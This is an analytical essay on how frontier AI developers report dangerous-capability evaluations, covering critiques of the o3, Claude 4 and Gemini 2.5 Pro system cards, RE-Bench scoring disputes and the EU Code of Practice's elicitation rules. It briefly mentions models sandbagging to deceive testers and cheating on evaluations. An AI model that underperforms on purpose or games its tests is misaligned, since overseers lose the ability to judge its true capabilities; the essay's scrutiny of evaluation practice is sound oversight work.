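Bowen and colleagues wanted governments to make the comparison compulsory. They pointed out that the second draft of the EU Code already called for it, so by March 2025 critics and rule-makers were making the same demand.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the use of a promise

By spring 2025, critics were also complaining that some system cards arrived late. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in the month of the Seoul summit, it said it had tested the model under its framework but did not yet publish the results. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of their paper, Bowen and colleagues objected that OpenAI had rated the model behind Deep Research as medium risk while promising to publish the system card later.

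Critics invoked the Seoul commitments most explicitly against Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled experimental, on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. In May, Anthropic published a full system card on the day it launched Claude 4, and Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the criticism Google and OpenAI had faced over delayed or missing cards. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

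Both sides can cite the text of the Seoul commitments. Google had promised to assess risks before deployment, to be transparent about how it did so, and to report its models' capabilities publicly. Three weeks is a long time for the public to use a model without that information. But the text doesn't define deployment or set a deadline for reports. A company can therefore argue that an experimental release doesn't count, or that a late report still keeps the promise, and no body has the authority to settle the question.

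Even so, the Seoul promise let the parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its word to their own government, which had co-hosted the summit. Without it, they could have argued only that the company ought to publish sooner. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, had predicted in the UK government's press release that the commitments would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". The letter is an example of that, though it dealt more with the timing of reports and the involvement of outside testers than with elicitation, for which the commitments contained no standard that critics could cite.

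There is little sign that the letter itself led to fuller reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google had already published a longer report in June, two months before the parliamentarians wrote.

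## Criticism of the spring 2025 reports and what developers changed

In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported dangerous-capability tests of o3, Claude 4 (Opus 4 and Sonnet 4) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed in the industry, which gave critics many specifics to examine. Two critiques made complaints specific enough to check against later reports. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, published his on 9 June 2025. Three of the researchers behind the STREAM checklist published theirs later that year, after grading the reports against it.

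### Grading the reports against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined every chemical and biological benchmark test in the three reports. For most tests, two of them separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and recorded their reasons. All three then met to resolve differences, and settled the few that remained by majority vote. Before finalising the marks, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. The Gemini report had a lighter check because only one analyst made the first pass.

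At least one report earned full credit on eight of the 23 criteria, and the best result on another eight was partial credit. A developer that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore have done fairly well, but no developer came close to this on any single test.

| Report | Best-documented test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (16 April) | ProtocolQA, on errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
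| Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | A selection from LAB-Bench, on biology research skills | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June) | A virology test and a weapons-knowledge test, tied | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests, such as those with human graders. Quality also varied within a report. OpenAI met 11 criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk.

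No report earned even partial credit on the other seven criteria, including the one on elicitation techniques (item 3 of the five). For any credit on that criterion, McCaslin and colleagues require only a brief description of the prompting and of how testers sampled answers, and a statement of whether the model had tools or a scaffold. A report that leaves out any of these items gets no credit, so all three developers, though they provided some information on elicitation, must have omitted at least one item for every test that Reed and colleagues graded.

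A report's length is a poor guide to how fully it discloses elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that 36 of the 122 pages in the Claude 4 system card cover severe risks, yet Anthropic fell short of the minimum on elicitation in its biology benchmarks.

Reed and colleagues applied a standard they had helped write, and they accept that other graders could reasonably disagree with some marks. STREAM also gives credit only for what is in the report itself, so a developer loses credit for details that readers could look up in a benchmark's original paper. The sample, however, makes the industry's reporting look better than it was, because Reed and colleagues chose reports detailed enough to grade, and some other companies had published too little about their tests, or nothing at all.

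### What the omissions hid

The o3 report shows how one choice of test conditions can mislead readers. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

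SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format probably hid this improvement because scores on it had already reached their ceiling.

SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI did not ignore it. However, Anthropic had already used the harder format for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, two months before the o3 report. Anthropic described it as the most challenging variant and said that the major developers shared the test through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI disclosed which format it used but did not warn that the format might hide an improvement. It did give a clear explanation of that kind for ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder.

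The answer format creates the same problem for readers as an elicitation technique, though it isn't strictly one. Reporting results under other conditions (item 4) would have solved this. With both formats side by side, readers could have seen that the 59% was weak evidence of progress.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six biology and chemistry benchmarks, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three benchmarks and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took the test in a harder format than Gemini did. Even so, the comparison with experts gives a very different picture of the model's ability than a chart showing it slightly ahead of another Gemini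 model.

Google was the only one of the three developers to publish labelled confidence intervals for the virology test. It also averaged 100 runs of each multiple-choice benchmark, shuffling the answers each time.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

Reed and colleagues graded how much developers had reported. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, asked whether the results justified the conclusion that the models were safe. He mainly complained that the models often seemed to perform well on the tests and that companies seldom explained why those results were reassuring. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and reported that o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests. It did not explain why it judged that o3 had not reached that point.

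His second complaint was under-elicitation. He thought companies were testing their models poorly and sharing too little for outsiders to tell how poorly. He admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples, because too little information was public for a systematic analysis. In the most dramatic example, other researchers raised Meta's score on one set of cyber tests from 5% to 100%. The example most useful for tracing later changes concerned RE-Bench.

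RE-Bench, designed by METR, is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human expert several hours. Anthropic ran four of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a scale on which 0 means no better than the solution the model starts with and 1 means as good as an expert's. The model averaged 0.24. Its predecessor, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Sonnet 3.6), scored 0.21, but METR had earlier obtained 0.51 for it on the same tasks. If METR's figure was the better measure of ability, Anthropic's test understated the predecessor's score by 0.30, ten times the difference it found between the two models.

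Anthropic acknowledged in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. It blamed differences in internal infrastructure and said it aimed to reduce them "in a future release". The card did not include METR's score, so readers could not tell from it how large the gap was. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse than METR's. He allowed that there might be a good reason for that, but thought Anthropic should explain it.

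He also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models credit for only one attempt at each AI research task, although in real work a user can often try several times and keep the best result. Google had at first also counted only one attempt, he wrote, and reported a score of about 0.15 on RE-Bench for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It later recalculated the score to allow for multiple attempts, which raised it to about 0.72.

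Some readers disagreed with parts of the post. One defended the companies' high danger thresholds, arguing that current tests do not require long-term memory or learning on the job, so even an excellent score may reveal little about real-world usefulness. On that view, under-elicitation also matters less, because the tests are weak evidence however well the model is elicited. This is a fair argument for caution about high scores but a poor defence of the reports, because the companies were using low scores as evidence of safety, and a low score from a badly elicited model is weak evidence of that.

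### Google's recalculation

In an update to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card dated 9 May 2025, a month before Stein-Perlman's critique, Google said it had corrected the RE-Bench chart and headline result, "which were recalculated using METR's methodology". The new score was 0.73. Google did not credit a critic or give a reason for the change.

Stein-Perlman's post appeared in June, too late to be the cause. Earlier criticism could be the cause, but it doesn't closely match the change. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune on 17 April that AI governance experts had criticised Google for releasing the model without documentation, and that one of them called the model card it eventually published "meager" and "worrisome". Those complaints were about a late and thin report, and a company could fully address them without changing how it scored one benchmark.

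A more likely reason for the correction is that Google's chart compared scores calculated in different ways. The chart shows Gemini next to human experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Google took the human and Claude figures from METR's original paper. If Google had scored Gemini differently, anyone at Google or METR who checked the chart could have noticed the mismatch. This is an inference, but it would explain why Google called the change a correction and named METR's method.

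The size of the change shows how much a score depends on how testers combine attempts. If a model scores 0.75 on one of five attempts and 0 on the other four, its average is 0.15 but its best result is 0.75. Gemini's results appear to have followed this pattern. Even after the correction, Google wrote in the same card that the model averaged roughly 10 to 30% of expert performance and could occasionally match or exceed the reference solution over multiple attempts.

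If METR scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the same method that Google adopted, scoring rather than weak elicitation may also explain part of the gap between Anthropic's score of 0.21 and METR's 0.51. It could even explain the entire gap, because switching to METR's method multiplied Google's score by almost five, while METR's score for the Claude model was only about two and a half times Anthropic's. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table of results for 37 models, lists both Google's model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet below 0.1, possibly on another scale.

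| Model | Source of the score | RE-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Anthropic, four tasks | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | METR, the same four tasks | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Stanford AIMS Lab | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's first calculation | about 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's recalculation | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stanford AIMS Lab | 0.07 |

None of these numbers means much to a reader who does not know which tasks the testers ran and how they combined the attempts.

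The recalculation improved Google's disclosure only a little. The card now pointed to a known scoring method, but Google did not describe the method or print the old score next to the new one. Google still concluded that Gemini was unlikely to speed up AI research much, because the model's median performance on RE-Bench was poor compared with experts. That may well be right, but the median comes from the typical attempt, while the new headline figure seems to come from the better ones. Google did not explain why the typical attempt was the right basis for judging risk.

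### The rest of the Gemini card

Criticism is a more plausible cause of a larger change in the same document. Google promised reports on dangerous-capability tests, "including one coming soon", in the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April. By 9 May, those results filled more than half of a 17-page card. Google made the promise the day before Fortune pointed out how little the card contained, so that article cannot have prompted it. But experts had already been complaining about the missing documentation, and their complaints may have influenced the promise, how quickly Google kept it, or both.

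The May card is uneven on the five items. Google clearly identified the two versions of the model and which tests it had run on each. It repeated some of the cyber tests on the newer version because the older version had set off an early warning. It relied on the older version's results for the other risk areas, arguing that they made it unlikely the newer version had reached a danger threshold.

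Google disclosed much less about elicitation for its cyber challenges than for ordinary benchmarks such as mathematics and coding. For the benchmarks, it gave the exact model identifiers, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. For the cyber challenges, it published how many the model solved and noted that it had withheld internet access for security reasons, but did not give the number of attempts.

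Two details in the card do help readers judge under-elicitation. In a footnote, Google disclosed that the older Gemini 1.5 Pro now performed significantly better on the cyber tests than in its original report, partly because of improvements to its scaffold. Google thereby acknowledged that the earlier result had understated what the model could do. The card also described how Google checked for faulty tests. On RE-Bench, staff and AI tools reviewed the best, median and worst attempts. In each cyber environment, they reviewed at least one successful attempt if there was one, and reviewed a failure only if there was not. Reviewing successes is a good way to catch cheating, but it can easily miss broken tools and formatting errors, which show up in failures.

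Stein-Perlman's complaints about the card had little visible effect on Google's next report. On 9 June he objected that the card did not compare Gemini with human experts on the biology and chemistry tests. The version that Reed and colleagues graded, published on 27 June, still contained no such comparison. Eighteen days may have been too short to change a report already in preparation, although human experts' scores on these benchmarks were available in published papers.

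Google DeepMind later partly answered his broader complaint by including some of the reasoning he had found missing in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. It described how it uses published literature, case studies and expert surveys to identify scenarios in which the model could help someone cause severe harm, and cautioned that its estimates of that harm were highly uncertain. The EU rules also applied by then, so the improvement cannot be credited to criticism alone.

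### Anthropic and the missing benchmark

Anthropic dropped RE-Bench, the benchmark behind its discrepancy with METR, from the autonomy tests in its next report, which covered Claude 4 and came out on 22 May 2025. Anthropic did not explain in that report why it had dropped the benchmark or what had caused the discrepancy. The change came 18 days before Stein-Perlman's post, so his post did not prompt it. Anthropic did not bring RE-Bench back after he complained, and the AI research tests in its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also omit it.

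Anthropic may have had good reasons to stop running the test. It had no duty to continue with a test that someone else designed, and its own research tasks may have been more relevant or less likely to have been seen by a model during training. But it had told readers that it aimed to make its scores more comparable, and it does not appear to have told them that it had abandoned that aim. The dispute has little bearing on current models, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.97 in the Stanford table. It is still useful evidence on whether criticism produces disclosure, because a critic asked a developer a precise question that a sentence or two could have answered, and apparently got no public reply.

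In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic also described its elicitation for the autonomy tests in exactly the same words as in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card three months earlier. It wrote that the model had "access to various tools" and that the company refined prompts by studying failures and used techniques such as self-reflection and external memory. Readers cannot tell which tools or prompts these were, or whether Anthropic had adapted any of them to the new models.

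Some evidence suggests that it had not adapted all of them. On a set of internal research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic wrote that it was still investigating, but that it had mainly optimised the prompts and configuration for Sonnet 3.7, which might explain some of the difference. This is a good disclosure under item 5 because it names a specific test, gives the scores and suggests a cause. It also fits poorly with the recycled paragraph, in which Anthropic said it continually refined its prompting. All three models were well below the threshold of 0.6, so better prompts would have had to raise Opus 4's score by more than two-thirds to change the result.

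### One attempt or several

Stein-Perlman's complaint about single attempts only partly fits the Claude 4 card. It applies better to the software engineering tests than to the internal research tasks, because Anthropic did report the best run on several of those. For example, it gave Opus 4's fastest result in a task on speeding up code, and noted that one attempt at training a simulated four-legged robot had crossed the threshold even though most had not.

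In one of these, the model tries to fix 42 real software problems that would each take a person more than an hour. Anthropic's threshold was an average of more than 21 problems (50%) over ten runs. Opus 4 averaged 16.6 and Sonnet 4 averaged 15.4.

Anthropic's rule for Claude 3 had required only one success in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily until it succeeds much more often, an argument Stein-Perlman quoted with approval. Under that rule, Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold if it had solved 22 different problems at least once. It solved almost 17 in an average run, so moderate variation between runs would have been enough to reach 22. Anthropic had the data to calculate how many problems Opus 4 solved at least once, but did not publish the number.

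The practical stakes were limited because Anthropic treated the test as an early checkpoint for autonomy, not as proof that a model was dangerous. It also reported that both models had crossed the threshold on the other checkpoint test, which involved removing near-duplicate lines from a file. But the choice between an average and a best-of-ten score could have decided the outcome of this test, and readers could not check whether it did.

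Anthropic handled the issue well elsewhere in the same card, where it published both average and best-of-30 scores for a set of creative biology questions. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Sonnet 4 scored 0.37 and 0.74. Anthropic argued that the average was the more faithful measure because an attacker would not be able to tell which of the 30 answers was right.

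That argument is reasonable for biology but weaker for software, because a programmer can run the code and discard the attempts that fail. Anthropic gave a principled reason for using averages in biology, where critics were least likely to object, but no comparable reason in software, where Stein-Perlman did object. The biology passage came out before his post, so Anthropic was already willing, at least on some tests, to report results under different conditions and explain its choice.

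Anthropic's first report after the post, on Claude Opus 4.1, gave the company little opportunity to reply. Anthropic judged the model too similar to Opus 4 to require new tests under its safety framework, but ran some automated tests voluntarily. The report is dated 5 August 2025, days after the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Any fuller answer in a later Anthropic card would have come when the company faced both the criticism and the new rules.

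### OpenAI's browsing correction and the unanswered complaints

OpenAI made one correction resembling what its critics had asked for, though it concerned factual accuracy rather than dangerous capabilities. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 product that can browse the internet, OpenAI compared the agent with o3. OpenAI noted that o3's scores were higher than in the original o3 card because it had previously tested o3 without browsing.

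Browsing appears to have nearly doubled o3's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. With browsing, o3 answered 95.4% correctly. Google's May card, which used OpenAI's own figures for OpenAI's models, lists o3 at 49.4%, presumably without browsing. OpenAI explained the change because a fair comparison with the new product required it, and did not mention any critic. The explanation is still a clear example of item 4, and it came before the EU duties began.

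None of the three companies appears to have published a direct reply to Stein-Perlman. Several of his complaints concern thresholds, which the five items do not cover, but a reader who doesn't know what score would count as dangerous cannot judge whether better elicitation would have changed the verdict. For example, OpenAI ruled out dangerous cyber abilities partly because its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI had not stated what score would have concerned it.

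Anthropic did publish thresholds for many tests, but Stein-Perlman called two of them absurd. One was for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic set the threshold at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions. The model beat the experts on 17, so it counted as below the threshold. He had a different objection to the cyber tests. For three simulated computer networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had generally done better than Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had already broken into two of the three, so he inferred that Opus 4's performance must be high, and he could not see how the result ruled out danger.

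The companies then changed their arguments for safety, which made part of his critique less relevant. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up post of 27 August 2025, described companies as now relying on their safeguards rather than on a model's lack of ability. Anthropic had done this for Opus 4 in May, when it said that it could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities. Once a developer concedes that a model may be dangerous in some risk area, under-elicitation there can do less harm, because a higher score would not change the precautions. It still matters for models and risks that the developer continues to call safe, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4's biological capabilities.

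Anthropic later moved away from pass-or-fail thresholds more generally. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the version of Anthropic's safety framework adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on them and more on an overall assessment of risk, which the company publishes in separate Risk Reports. This might be a response to complaints that the thresholds were arbitrary, but the timing doesn't favor any one explanation. The change came eight months after Stein-Perlman's post, after the EU duties and SB 53 had taken effect, and after models had become far more capable.

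### Whether anyone adopted STREAM

STREAM came out in August 2025, the month the EU duties began, so unlike Stein-Perlman's post, it had no period in which its effect could be observed on its own. Developers had also seen some of its contents earlier, because McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts while drafting it, including people at frontier AI companies, and adjusted the standard in response. A developer could have started to report more because of a draft, and McCaslin and colleagues could have included a criterion because companies already found it easy to meet.

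No system card appears to cite STREAM, but this is only weak evidence that nobody used it, since a developer could follow a checklist without naming it. Stronger evidence would be a later card that met some of the seven criteria that no report met in spring 2025. A sample question from a private biology test, with the dangerous parts blacked out and a note on whether it was typical, would be a fairly distinctive match, as would a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. A fuller account of prompts and token limits would be a weaker sign, since several critics and standards had asked for one.

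Reed and colleagues recommended that others repeat their STREAM comparison on newer reports. Nobody appears to have published such a follow-up, although the *Gender Shades* audit of facial analysis software had one. Their impression was that reports had become more detailed over time, but they graded only one season of reports and did not measure a trend. Another team could start from their marks and written reasons for each criterion.

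## The EU Code of Practice and the reports of August to December 2025

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. They are heaviest for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not specify most of the methods. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, released on 10 July, describes them in more detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

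Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may comply with the Act by other appropriate methods. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the chapter's opening pages. The Act binds every developer that places such a model on the EU market, but only signatories have promised to follow the Code's instructions on elicitation.

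By 30 July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online summary. Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that xAI must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

The technology lawyers' society SCL reported in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that the European Commission can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models but only from 2027 for models already on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began, so the earlier date applies to it. The models in the spring reports (o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were already on the market and had the longer grace period.

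### What signatories promised on elicitation

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model so that testers can measure the full range of what it can likely do. This definition is broader than the one in most system cards because it also covers a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave.

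Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. Its examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting computing time, rate limits, scaffolds and tools. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods developers accept as best and "state of the art" as going beyond that, so on paper a company that only tests as well as its rivals does not meet the standard.

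The appendix also sets two minimum requirements for testers. They must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and they must test the model as the developer expects customers to use it, including with the same tools and scaffold. A developer that plans to sell its model as a coding agent with a command line could not rely on tests in which the model only wrote text.

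The strictness of the first requirement depends on the company, because under Measure 2.2 each signatory writes the risk scenarios that determine which attackers it must consider. A scenario about a lone novice calls for much less elicitation than one about a well-funded criminal group. For protecting a model against theft, the chapter describes an attacker comparable to a group of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it sets no such figures for elicitation.

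Appendix 3.4 describes the resources test teams should have for good elicitation: the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. It gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Measure 4.1 requires a company to add a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty from sources such as remaining under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Suppose a model scores 48% on a test with a danger threshold of 60%. If better elicitation later raised the previous model's score by a third, the same correction would put the new model at 64%, over the threshold. Google acknowledged that Gemini 1.5 Pro did significantly better on cyber tests with an improved scaffold, and a past result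 like this should widen the margin.

Anthropic had already built a similar margin into its thresholds for Claude 3. The Code commits all signatories to such a margin but does not specify its size.

### What the Model Report must contain

Signatories document all this in a Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires them to provide every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risks, and to describe how they ran and scored the tests and how they elicited the model. They must also compare the scores with human baselines, where these apply, and across model versions and test settings.

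A separate provision requires signatories to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". This resembles the comparison that Bowen and colleagues wanted, but it compares risks rather than test scores. Because Measure 3.4 allows companies to express risk in words, a signatory could perhaps satisfy the provision by rating a risk "high" without safeguards and "moderate" with them. It would still have to supply the scores under the other provision, but not necessarily in pairs that isolate the effect of the safeguards.

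Signatories must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These could reveal problems that a summary would not show, such as a broken tool or a model that refuses half the questions, but five samples can miss less frequent faults. If a fault appears in 20% of a test's transcripts, five random transcripts have a 67% chance of including it (1 − 0.8^5). If it appears in 5%, the chance is only 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 transcripts to raise it to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and signatories must provide, without being asked, any individual transcript that materially affects how they understand a risk.

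The Model Report thus covers all five items, while the public summary that the Code also provides for covers very little.

| Item | What the AI Office receives | What a public summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The versions on the market and how they differ in risks and safeguards; scores across versions | Nothing specific |
| Safeguards active | All safeguards and their limitations; the comparison with the fully elicited model | A high-level description of the safeguards |
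| Elicitation techniques | How the company elicited the model | Nothing specific |
| Results under other conditions | Scores across test settings | High-level results of the risk assessment |
| Remaining under-elicitation | Details of the safety margin | Nothing specific |

### Who reads it

Companies send the Model Report to the AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version promptly. The interim version must justify the release and describe the safety margin, but need not include the description of elicitation under Measure 7.3. Even the AI Office may therefore wait three weeks after a release to learn how the company elicited the model, about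 as long as the public waited for Google's first model card on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the company presumably makes the first judgement. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's test for being as safe as an earlier one, which could exempt some minor releases.

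Measure 10.2's exception for commercial information is looser than the one in the Seoul commitments, because it does not require companies to weigh secrecy against the benefit to society. A company that signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments has therefore made a stronger promise of public transparency in the commitments, which are older and voluntary, and which nobody enforces.

Because the regulator and the public receive such different documents, the Code could greatly improve disclosure to the regulator without changing what the public sees. Suppose a developer's model was still solving more cyber tasks when it reached a limit of 2 million tokens. The developer would have to tell the AI Office how it elicited the model and how its safety margin allowed for abilities it had missed. It could publish a summary saying only that the model stayed below the cyber threshold and that filters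 block harmful requests. That summary would meet the Code's description of a public summary but earn no credit for disclosing elicitation techniques or remaining under-elicitation.

*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary from the week the Code came out, predicted that the Code would probably make companies' practices safer. That could happen without any evidence of it appearing in system cards.

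Some information could still reach the public indirectly. A company may give the AI Office its Model Report through a public link, and a company that has already written a detailed report could publish most of it with little extra work. The Code does not prescribe a title or format for the public summary, so an ordinary system card could serve as the summary. Readers could then tell that the card had a legal purpose only if the company mentioned it.

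Outside testers can also reveal under-elicitation. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. A company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If the evaluators elicited a much higher score than the company had reported, readers would learn about the under-elicitation even if the company had described it only to the regulator.

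A signatory could also mention in its system card which details it had given the AI Office. STREAM would credit those details only if the signatory also had an attestation from the AI Office, which the Code does not provide for.

### The first reports under the duties

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared public reports from eight developers with Appendix 3.2. It covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September, but not Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November. The Institute looked for elicitation techniques, so its findings mainly concern three of the five items and do not show how well the companies identified model versions or discussed remaining under-elicitation.

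| Item | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards active | Helpful-only versions in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Helpful-only versions "where relevant", without naming the tests |
| Elicitation techniques | Prompts revised after studying failures; tools; details of one cyber scaffold | Tools in cyber tests; scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" |
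| Results under other conditions | Five-attempt results on long-form virology questions; extended thinking | Twelve-attempt results on cyber tests; several runs of AI research tests |

Both cards partly meet the first two of these items. The last row is harder to mark because a score that counts success in any of twelve attempts describes only one condition, and readers also need the single-attempt score to see how much the extra attempts helped.

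Anthropic's disclosure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet card of February 2025 most clearly in its detail. Anthropic specified five attempts on the virology questions, whereas in February it had not given the number of attempts in its biology tests. It also described how the scaffold for CyberGym, a test involving software vulnerabilities, handled resets and automatic summaries, and reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests. It had already disclosed other practices, such as revising prompts after studying failures, in its February and May cards.

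These additions fit earlier criticism at least as well as they fit the Code. STREAM's minimum requirements for elicitation include the number of attempts, and AISI had called on evaluators to publish token limits. Appendix 3.2 of the Code also lists adjusting computing time and scaffolds, but it governs how companies test, and Measure 10.2 does not require them to publish any of it. If the Code did prompt the additions, it was most likely because Anthropic had to record the details for the AI Office and then saw little reason to leave them out of the public card.

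OpenAI's card listed custom post-training, scaffolding and prompting among the techniques the company had used, but the Institute found that it did not specify which evaluations involved which technique. A reader who sees a low score on a biology test therefore cannot tell whether it came from a helpful-only version of the model. Measure 7.3 requires the company to describe how it elicited the model in its relevant evaluations, so the AI Office should receive the details that the public card leaves out.

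Stein-Perlman had complained that OpenAI gave its models credit for only one attempt. The several runs of AI research tests address that complaint only if OpenAI counted the best run. Averaging several runs makes a score more precise, but the score still measures what the model achieves in one attempt.

Google's May 2025 card on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not give the number of attempts on the cyber challenges. The Institute's entry for Google lists 10 to 50 attempts, along with run lengths for the AI research tests. Google presumably added these figures in its longer report of June 2025, before the Code was final, which is too early for the duties to explain the change directly.

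For the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), the Institute entered "Not Mentioned". This entry covers only public reports, so it does not show whether the developers did such testing. xAI stands out because it had signed the safety chapter, but the model in question, Grok 4, came out in July 2025, before the duties began. Even for a newer model, xAI would not have had to describe its elicitation publicly.

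OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already the three companies with reports detailed enough for Reed and colleagues to grade in spring 2025, before there was a final Code to sign. The gap in November 2025 between the three reports with detail and the five with none looks much like that earlier gap, so signing the Code may not explain it.

### Signs of the Code's influence

The techniques in the Institute's table are a poor test of the Code's influence, because developers had been using terms such as "scaffolding" and "tools" for years. Sorting a system card under the headings of Appendix 3.2 will produce matches whatever the company's reasons were. More distinctive signs would be an explicit safety margin for under-elicitation, a comparison with a "fully elicited" model, or a statement that the tests matched the abilities of particular misuse actors. None of these appears among the Institute's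 examples, but its entries are short and the Institute was not searching for particular phrases.

Google's reporting on Gemini 3 Pro matches the Code more closely. Google described its dangerous-capability tests in a separate Frontier Safety Framework report. This resembles the Code's structure, in which a company has one general framework and reports on how it applied that framework to each model. Google's methods for identifying harmful scenarios and estimating the harm, which included literature reviews and expert surveys, also resemble what signatories promise. Measure 2.2 calls for risk scenarios, Measure 3.1 suggests literature reviews, historical incidents and expert panels, and Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be.

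The same passages partly answered Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing reasoning, but he had not asked for this particular set of methods, so the Code explains their content somewhat better. The match with the Code is far from conclusive, since risk analysts in many fields use literature reviews and expert surveys. It also concerns how Google thinks about harm rather than how it elicited the model's capabilities, so it does not raise Google's score on the five items.

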